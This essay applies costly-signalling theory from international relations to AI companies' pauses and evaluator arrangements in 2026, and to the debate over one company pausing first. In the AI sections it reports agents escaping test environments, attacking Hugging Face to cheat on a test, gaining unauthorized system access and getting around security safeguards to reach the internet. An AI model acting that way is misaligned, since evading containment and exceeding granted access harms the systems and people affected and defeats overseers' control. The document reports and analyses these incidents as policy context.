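A hypothetical example shows how arming as a precaution can backfire. Suppose a state would lose 10 points if a hostile rival caught it unprepared, and 4 points in an arms race. If it arms, it loses 4 whatever the rival is like. If it does not arm, it loses 10 only if the rival is hostile, so arming is better only if the chance of hostility is above 40%. But if the race also brings a 10% chance of a war in which even a prepared state would lose another 20 points, the state loses 6 on average by arming,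 and should arm only if the chance of hostility is above 60%.

A signal can be useful here without proving the rival's intentions. If the state puts the chance that its rival is hostile at 70%, it should arm. If the rival then makes a concession that a peaceful state would be twice as likely to make as a hostile one, the estimate should fall to 54%, and restraint becomes the better choice.

The offensive realists have a much better case when a mistake would be fatal. If being caught unprepared would lose the state 1,000 points instead of 10, it should arm whenever the chance of hostility is above 0.6%, and hardly any signal could bring the estimate that low. So the two camps disagree partly about what a state stands to lose. Worst-case thinking makes more sense for a small country beside a powerful neighbour than for a country with a secure nuclear arsenal.

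Rosato's critics can draw an argument from his own account of why great powers avoid arms cuts. If cuts are as dangerous as he says, a state that makes a large one has done something unusual, and its rivals should take that into account.

In a 2021 book, Rosato argued that states mistrusted each other even in relationships that others cite as examples of trust, such as Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He may be right about the mistrust, but the superpowers still withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons in 1991. They needed only enough trust for that step, which was not very risky by then.

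His point about future intentions is harder to answer, because no signal can reveal plans that nobody has made yet. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer agreements that a rival cannot break in secret, and to keep the means to respond if it breaks one. But the same uncertainty applies to friendly countries, and governments do not arm equally against all their neighbours.

In an experiment, Yoder and Haynes found worst-case thinking in some players but not in others, and they think national cultures and institutions may help explain it. Their example is the first Trump administration, which was highly confident that China was hostile while experts disagreed widely.

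### How distrust explains away concessions

Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to fit new information into what they already believe. Someone who thinks a rival is hostile will see its threats as evidence of its true character and its concessions as the result of pressure, weakness or cunning, so the belief survives whatever the rival does. The political scientist Deborah Larson applied similar ideas to the Cold War in *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), arguing that mistrust made the superpowers miss chances for agreement.

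An observer who reads a rival's concession as weakness may decide that pressure is working and apply more of it. If the rival meant to reassure, it then has less reason to try again.

Such suspicion is sometimes justified. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its own programme, and observers who dismissed the signature as a trick would have been right. A sceptic is biased if nothing the rival did would change the sceptic's mind. One safeguard against this bias is to decide in advance what a hostile rival would be unlikely to do. American analysts did this in April 1989, when they listed the signs that would show whether Gorbachev was sincere.

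Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested how people's existing views affect their interpretation of costly signals. They expected a signal's effect to depend on who received it, whereas theorists usually treat its cost as a property of the signal itself. They ran two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

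In one study of signals meant to reassure, the people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart. This is a serious problem for reassurance, because a government usually most needs to convince the people who distrust it most.

Kertzer and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with motivated scepticism, the tendency to dismiss unwelcome evidence more readily than welcome evidence. They are right not to claim more, because opinions can also diverge without bias. Suppose two people agree that a trustworthy Iran would be three times as likely as a hostile one to accept an inspection. If Iran accepts, someone who saw a 50% chance that it was trustworthy should move to 75%, while someone who began at 5% should move only to 14%. The gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to 61, although both treated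 the evidence the same way.

If sceptics doubt a signal because of bias, a government can offer what they have said would convince them. If they are reasoning correctly from very low trust, it needs stronger evidence or a series of signals. Survey respondents do not make foreign policy, but Kertzer has found in other work that leaders and the public tend to respond to experiments in similar ways.

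### What a receiver learns by always reciprocating

Even an unbiased receiver can make a rival's behaviour harder to interpret. Osgood's plan relies on reciprocation, which generally wins cooperation. But *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (Haynes and Yoder, 2024) shows that reciprocation also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of what a rival wants. If a government reliably rewards good behaviour, even a hostile rival has a strong reason to behave well.

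Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is trustworthy. A trustworthy rival will behave well this year in any case. A hostile one could gain between 0 and 10 points by misbehaving, with every amount equally likely, and will behave well only if the reward for doing so is greater than the gain from misbehaving.

| Value of the reward for good behaviour | Chance that a hostile rival behaves well | Chance that this rival behaves well | Trust after good behaviour |
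|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 86% | 35% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 46% |
| 2 | 20% | 44% | 68% |

If the government offers the most generous reward, it will probably have a quiet year, but good behaviour raises its trust in the rival only from 30% to 35%. The smallest reward carries a greater risk of trouble, but if the rival behaves well anyway, trust rises to 68%. That is above the 57% a side needed in the simplified version of Kydd's model before it would risk everything at once.

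The better policy depends partly on which side is gaining power. If the rival is growing stronger, the government needs to learn its intentions early, while it can still respond. If the balance of power is stable, or the present danger is acute, the government may reasonably reward good behaviour without worrying much about the motive, because a hostile rival that behaves well for twenty years only because it benefits from doing so does no harm in that time.

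Being sparing with rewards has another danger, not shown in the table. A trustworthy rival whose restraint goes unanswered may decide that the government is hostile and start arming. The government can reduce this problem by choosing rewards that a peaceful rival would value more than an aggressive one would. For example, a promise not to station troops near the border matters more to a rival that fears invasion than to one that plans to invade, whereas extra income from trade is useful to both.

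Bad behaviour can also mislead. In the table, only hostile rivals misbehave, but Yoder points out that a friendly rising power may contribute little to international order because a stronger country already maintains it. In the late nineteenth century, Britain had trouble telling whether the United States, which kept high tariffs, shared its preference for an open world economy or would later work against one.

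### Decisions at home

Most of the signals that theorists study make the sender vulnerable to its rival. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her co-authors have recently argued that domestic decisions often build trust better. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, such decisions can help reveal a state's aims abroad without letting an untrustworthy rival exploit that state.

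The result of scrapping missiles depends heavily on whether a country's rival scraps its own, but most of the consequences of freeing political prisoners are the same whatever the rival does. A government that refuses to free prisoners therefore can't plausibly say it was afraid of being cheated.

McManus and her co-authors added this difference to a two-round model much like Kydd's. In their version, as in the simplified example, arms cuts and similar steps can't build trust once it is very low. Decisions whose results depend little on the rival can build trust at any level, and they don't have to be small. They work less well when trust is high, because a hostile government can then expect enough from a trusting rival that it will carry out reforms it dislikes.

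A domestic decision is informative only if governments that make it also tend to be peaceful abroad. Suppose that 80% of trustworthy governments would free their dissidents and only 20% of hostile ones would. A rival that sees dissidents freed should then raise its trust from 10% to 31%. That is far below 57%, but the simplified version of Kydd's model had a useful first step at about 30% and none at 10%. If trust has risen this much on both sides, the two governments can go on to a modest arms cut that would have been pointless before.

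McManus and her co-authors' main evidence is Gorbachev's reforms at home. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, said that the release of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Kydd had called the INF treaty the first important costly signal, but McManus and her co-authors think these reforms helped make the treaty possible.

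The other case is South Korea, where General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in May 1961. American intelligence could not rule out that Park, who had once had Communist ties, was a long-term Communist agent, so the United States withheld recognition. Park then cracked down on Communists at home and pushed through economic reforms. By October the American ambassador wrote that the new government "offers much hope", and Park visited the White House before the end of the year. The decisions that reassured Washington were far from liberal, but they suggested that Park would side with the United States.

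The two cases don't establish how often this works. Gorbachev's reforms overlapped with his foreign concessions, so nobody can measure their effects separately. South Korea was a weak country seeking a protector, not a rival in an arms race, and the United States badly wanted an anti-Communist government there. Rosato would add that a government's character at home is a poor guide to its plans abroad.

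Domestic reforms can also be very dangerous for the government that makes them, even when its foreign rival cannot exploit them. The danger makes such reforms harder to fake, but few governments will take that risk just to reassure another state.

### Sadat in Jerusalem

Egypt and Israel had fought four wars in less than thirty years when the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, told his parliament in November 1977 that he was willing to go to Jerusalem. Ten days later he landed in Israel, where he became the first Arab leader to address its parliament. Sadat accepted Israel's existence but demanded the return of all the land it had taken in 1967 and a state for the Palestinians. He gave up no tanks or territory, but he dealt openly with Israel, which Arab governments had refused to do for three decades, before it had promised him anything in return. His foreign minister resigned and other Arab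 governments were furious. Israel's military chief had warned that the visit might be a trick, but a ruler who only wanted to gain time for another war would have had little reason to provoke such opposition.

Small gestures would probably not have had the same effect as Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem, since Israelis could have explained each one away and Arab governments might have overlooked them. Sadat said that the psychological barrier between the two peoples made up 70% of the problem, and only something dramatic was likely to break it. But Egypt and Israel had already agreed to separate their forces in 1974 and again in 1975, and their envoys had met secretly in Morocco two months before the visit. After it, the two countries still needed sixteen months of hard bargaining, with American mediation, to reach a peace treaty.

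The political positions of Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, helped them make peace. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) argues that hawks and doves have opposite advantages in peacemaking. Voters are more likely to believe a hawk who says that an agreement serves the country, because a hawk would not normally want one. A dove is more willing to cooperate, which appeals to the other side, but voters may suspect that a dove would make a deal under any conditions. Begin was a hawk who could win support for peace at home. Sadat did not depend on voters and could act boldly on his own preference for a settlement.

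Goldfien finds the same combination, an elected hawk and an unelected dove, in Reagan and Gorbachev. Both of his cases have this pairing and ended in better relations, so they cannot show how often other pairings succeed or fail. Sadat's freedom from voters did not protect him from Islamist soldiers, who shot him dead at a military parade in October 1981. His successor nevertheless kept the treaty.

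## Delays and pauses by AI companies in 2026

Companies that train the most capable AI models face a problem similar to the one Osgood and Kydd described among governments. A company that slows down to work on safety may lose customers and researchers to one that does not. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had held back some of their most advanced training. Most of these delays followed security failures, which would have given even a reluctant company reason to stop. Anthropic gave better evidence of its intentions when it let outside evaluators into its offices and when it delayed a model even though, by its own account, no incident had forced it to.

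### The July statement and the August pauses

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The companies came to use "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

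Anthropic and OpenAI had differed in emphasis a month before the July statement. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development and promised to help build the systems for doing so. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. The July statement was compatible with both positions because it asked a government to act and did not commit any company to slowing down.

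Signing was therefore cheap talk, but it may still have been useful. In Charness's stag hunt experiments, messages worked well between players who both gained by cooperating. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller company, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

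By then OpenAI had a more urgent reason to slow down. According to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), one of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped its test environment and joined other agents in attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks.

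On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that for two weeks the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". But on 28 August it restarted the large run, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and four days later it said it would release Astra soon.

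OpenAI reported that the new safeguards came at great cost and delayed its research, and estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. However, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's own safety rules, its Preparedness Framework, required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. A public rule like this ties a company's hands to some extent, because ignoring it would be embarrassing. The constraint is weak when the company can change the rule, and OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

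Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and a fourth in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

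The pauses overlapped, but neither looks like a response to the other. Each company paused because of what its own models had done, and told the public afterwards. Osgood's rule was to announce each step well in advance. A company with a security emergency can hardly delay its response to give that notice, so these pauses may have been sensible safety measures that gave rivals little information.

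Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called them a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies should use the extra time to build preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Outsiders cannot tell how much the pause contributed to this improvement, because OpenAI also credited several long-running research projects.

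### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

On 11 September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers (summarized in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). Churchill had attached the same kind of condition to the naval holiday. A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until its rivals agree.

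The next day, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did.

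This was the closest any company came to Osgood's plan. Amodei explained the general policy, announced a specific step in advance and did not make it conditional. Anthropic began carrying out the step within five weeks. Amodei departed from the plan in one respect, by calling on governments to require the other companies to do the same. Osgood would have let those companies choose their own response.

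The evaluators matter for verification, although they do not slow anything down themselves. Training happens on a company's own computers, where a rival cannot see whether it has stopped. The United States had the same problem after it renounced biological weapons, because destroying its stocks could not prove that it had no others. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

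On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings, which the company says could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets.

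Anthropic also brought in the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least a billion dollars in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for the evaluators' work.

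SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties to a company could lawfully audit it.

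Anthropic agrees in principle that evaluators should be independent, for example by owning no shares in the company they assess. It also says that they make its own responsibility for safety easier to verify but do not replace it. Neither reply addresses the point about authority. In Quek's terms, the evaluators are an installment cost, which Anthropic incurs for as long as it lets them stay. But sending them away would be conspicuous, which gives the arrangement some force even without a law behind it.

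METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This suggests that the summer's pauses had not slowed the company much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so rivals could not fully check the estimate.

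### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that they accused the companies' leaders of making an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

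American antitrust law generally lets a company hold back a product on its own, but not by agreement with its competitors. That favours the unconditional steps Osgood recommended over a joint pause. But Osgood also wanted the initiator to invite a response, and the process continues only if the rival visibly gives one. A plaintiff can describe this exchange as an offer and acceptance that form an agreement.

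The suit's allegations are unproven and it may fail, but it still gives lawyers a reason to advise executives not to say that they are slowing down in response to a rival. Without such statements, the rival may not realise that its own restraint has had any effect. A conditional offer such as Altman's makes one company's restraint depend on another's, so it seems more exposed to this kind of claim than Anthropic's commitment to evaluators.

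The legal risk is greatest for a collective pause, which might also do the most good. Lawfare argues that a pause has to be collective and verifiable to be effective, and cites the example of 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

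A law that required every company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than making agreements with each other. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November about a formal exemption for such agreements, most opposed it, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

### The announcements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require all frontier companies to assess risks, submit to testing and accept embedded evaluators. It would also block them from training or releasing more capable models unless safety improved to match, and limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI. To show that Anthropic believed in these principles, he described several steps the company had taken alone.

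The best-known delay was in pretraining, the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would extend it if necessary.

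Anthropic also began an experiment in which, after training a model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. And it had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

OpenAI published its own proposals later the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. They also proposed requiring companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive levels of capability. In a commentary with the same title, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a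 little harsh, since the second proposal would bind a company if somebody else judged its safeguards. But if limits can "evolve", a company can also raise them whenever it wants to pass them.

In September, OpenAI also postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This delay received less attention and, like the August pause, followed a failure that OpenAI would have had to deal with anyway.

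### What the delays cost and what they achieved

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half that lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. The estimates, in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, are medians with wide uncertainty.

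| Step | Estimated setback |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up while AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

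The first figure is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect, but even a week would be a small effect for a six-week delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it keeps each new model out of the research that produces the next one. If AI is speeding up that research, each wait delays later models too.

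Amodei suggested that the government should initially make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of that, which is reasonable for a company acting alone. Lifland also values the experiment as practice, which is one use of the first steps in GRIT. But the figure for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait would cover every small improvement to a model, whereas Anthropic's wait covers only models that advance the frontier.

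A costly step need not have much effect. Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales of its next model, and some customers to a rival that releases first, yet postpone the danger by only a few days. The lost sales matter more to a rival trying to judge Anthropic's intentions, but everyone else has more reason to care about how long the danger is postponed.

The two estimates also lead to different conclusions about the signal. In the simplified version of Kydd's model, the first step had to be between 0.42 and 0.57 of the stakes when trust was 0.4. If the stakes are a three-month lead, a six-week setback is 0.46 of them, within that range. If the delay sets Anthropic back by only two or three days, the step is about 0.03 of the stakes, and almost any company would be willing to copy it. A lead in time is only a rough substitute for the stakes in Kydd's model. Still, Anthropic can't easily claim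 the delay was a great sacrifice if its research hardly slowed.

### Would a company with no wish to slow down have done the same?

The table compares the steps with two of Osgood's rules and with Kydd's main condition, that an untrustworthy side would not imitate the signal. An untrustworthy company here is one that would exploit its rivals' restraint by racing ahead.

| Step | Did the company announce it in advance? | Could outsiders check it? | Why an untrustworthy company might do it too |
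|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | No | Only from OpenAI's own account | It had a breach to deal with and rules to follow |
| Anthropic's summer pause | No | Only from Anthropic's own account | It had several incidents to deal with |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Yes | Partly, since METR publishes but Anthropic can redact | It would get good publicity and could end the access |
| OpenAI's September delay | No | Only from OpenAI's own account | It had another breach to deal with |
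| Anthropic's six-week delay | Only after it had begun, but before it ended | Perhaps by evaluators inside the company | It would want to protect its model from theft |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes | Perhaps by evaluators inside the company | It could decide that few models qualify |

Security work is weak evidence of restraint because it protects the company as well as the public. A company that wanted to win the race would especially want to stop competitors from stealing its model. Alignment work is slightly stronger evidence, but companies also have a commercial reason to do it, since an unreliable model is hard to sell. Starting in April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security. This looks like foresight, but a company with purely commercial aims could have shown it too.

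Share sales could have encouraged or discouraged a pause. In September OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of about a trillion dollars. A public show of caution might reassure investors after the incidents, but a long pause might make them worry about growth. Nolan thought that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety without slowing so much that customers left. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after its shares began trading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it had raised 81 billion dollars by then. The announcement could no longer affect the price of that sale, and the money made a delay easier to afford.

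The November delay is more informative than the summer's pauses because no incident prompted it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic is trustworthy. After a serious breach, a trustworthy company might pause 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 80% of the time, so a pause should raise the rival's estimate only to 34%. With no breach, a trustworthy company might delay a model 40% of the time and an untrustworthy one 10% of the time, so a delay should raise the estimate to 63%.

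This depends on the delay being real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. The Soviet Union aroused the same suspicion in 1985 when it stopped nuclear tests just after finishing a series. If an untrustworthy company could present a natural gap as a delay 30% of the time, the rival's estimate would rise only to 36%.

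Other commenters defended Anthropic. Jacob Young expected that an employee would expose a fake pause, since Amodei had described the delay so publicly. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also sacrificing capabilities work by moving many researchers to safety. These arguments are reasonable, and METR's team might also notice a deception. However, METR had not publicly confirmed the delay when Amodei announced it.

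In a third, less reassuring defence, Afterimage thought that Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for a small advantage, and would fake a pause only when superintelligence was less than a few months away. If Afterimage is right, Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is a poor guide to what it would do when its rivals most need to trust it. The same worry arises in Kydd's model about a patient rival that waits for the largest gain.

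### Who answered

Several leaders gave verbal support. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards in mid-September, while saying that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July statement, named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the prominent figures who supported having the ability to slow down.

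There is much less evidence that anyone changed their training in response. The breach is enough to explain OpenAI's September delay, even though the delay came soon after Amodei's first essay. When Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, Nolan counted it as only the second leading company to reveal one. Meta had not announced a pause by then, although it had discovered a breach similar to OpenAI's and so had much the same reason to stop. Lotz's 30 November account also describes delays only at OpenAI and Anthropic. No public evidence shows that Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer slowed its training because these two had.

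Amodei also expects good practices to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This can work even if rivals distrust Anthropic, as long as they want the same employees, customers and good press. He concedes that the approach works best for a leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

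Competition of this kind may be better at getting companies to hire outside evaluators than at getting them to delay models. A company can hire evaluators without falling behind, and in the White House accord later in September, AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But a company that delays a model gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, and those that do may attract some of the same customers and recruits.

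## The proposal that one AI company pause first

Anthropic continued the rest of its research during its six-week delay. That autumn, people who feared that advanced AI could end in catastrophe were debating whether a leading company should go further and stop making its models more capable, even if no rival joined it. Anthropic had warned in June that a slowdown by one developer could backfire if less cautious ones kept going, according to the Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In his November essay, which Lifland quotes, Amodei called any stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

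### Alexander's case against stopping alone

The debate began on 31 October with *Against SURA* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for a view he thinks has become too popular among people worried about AI. On this view, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop regardless of what its rivals do, and its employees should quit, even those who work on safety. A worried country should also restrict AI on its own. Alexander mainly objects that this view includes no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

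Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause that would ideally last for decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on ways to make people more intelligent, or governments would try to make the pause last indefinitely. Plan C is his fallback if nobody can arrange that. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest company that doesn't would allow. They would use the time for alignment research, then release a superintelligence they hope is aligned just before the other company caught up. Alexander admits that this is dangerous but can't think of a better plan if the world fails to agree on a pause.

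Plan C depends on when the companies use their lead. Alexander wants them to wait until they have AIs on the brink of superintelligence, because such AIs could help with the research. A company that stops today uses up its lead while it has only weaker models to help. If it never restarts, companies that care less about alignment will decide how the race ends.

Alexander supports pausing if everyone does it. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on his blog, one character proposes that America and China both stop training new models, and the other keeps objecting that China would race ahead if America stopped alone. His critics thought he had now made a mistake similar to the second character's by attacking the weakest version of his opponents' proposal.

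### Irving's conditional pause

Three days later, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) described a version of the proposal that he thought survived Alexander's objections. In it, a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped capabilities research. The company may stop only its frontier training runs, or also the small-scale research meant to make later models more capable.

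The company defines the pause itself, based on its existing teams and projects. This is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every rival, and it disrupts the company's other work less. The company also says it would like to adapt and strengthen the definition with other companies and countries, so that it gradually fits what they can do too. Osgood let each government choose its own steps for much the same reason.

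Capabilities staff would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. OpenAI took a limited step in this direction when it shifted resources to safety during its August pause (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Finally, if the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training. This answers Alexander's main complaint, because the company has a plan in case the race continues.

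Irving doesn't think a promise to pause if others do is easier to obtain than a pause, even though the company seems to risk nothing by making it. The company must later decide whether its rivals' behaviour has triggered the promise. The evidence will be ambiguous, and interpreting it requires guesses about the rivals' strategy. Companies don't tend to act on evidence of that kind.

Suppose company A has promised to pause once it is 80% sure that company B has stopped training. A starts out 30% sure, and then B releases nothing for two months. If such a gap is 95% likely when B has stopped and 60% likely when B is still training, A's estimate should rise only to 40%, so A can keep training without clearly breaking its promise. Outside evaluators working at B then report that training has stopped. If they would report this 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false,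 A's estimate should rise to 86%, and A must pause to keep its promise.

Irving's own plan doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because a company that has paused must still judge whether anyone has followed. But this doubt arises after one company has already paused, which gives the others something to respond to. If every company instead waits for proof that the others have stopped, they all keep training.

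### What a lead is worth

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) sided with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, but Decker says his views are independent of it. He argues that caution costs money, through monitoring or delays, and that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford it. If the leaders paused now, he says, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

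Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. He expects a pause now to look as silly in hindsight as OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model. But the leaders would need to know when to start using up their lead by pausing, and METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before makes it risky to assume they have three years.

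He also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause until someone does would be permanent. This is a good objection to a pause that ends only with proof of safety, but it doesn't apply to Irving's, which ends if rivals fail to follow.

Some people oppose AI for reasons unrelated to safety, and Decker thinks companies will treat their warnings as a ploy, like a ceasefire request from an enemy at a disadvantage. A leading company that pauses first is less open to that suspicion than a trailing one, because the leader gives up an advantage.

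The leading companies may have only a small lead to protect. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on alignment when its models reach the limit of what it can control. If so, a pause today would endanger Anthropic's position in the race but sacrifice very little of the research time that Plan C is supposed to provide.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Alexander that Plan A will probably fail and that a large share of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. He considers this Alexander's strongest point, but he thinks many of the actions Alexander criticizes would help both plans, though perhaps not equally. He expects reasonable forms of stopping alone to improve Plan C's chances too, though he isn't sure. He thinks anyone helping to build something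 that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue.

Mowshowitz also questions whether safety-minded companies need to lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that when Anthropic races to set an example, it encourages others both to copy its safety practices and to race, and that it could set the example from second place.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, points out that the plan's first step is for companies that see themselves as the responsible ones to race and widen their lead. He thinks this is equivalent to openly nationalistic calls to win the race, despite its gentler tone. He judges conduct by whether the world would be better if everyone behaved that way. He cites Alexander's own earlier writing,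 which praised honest debate because it favours people who are right, while force works equally well for good and bad people.

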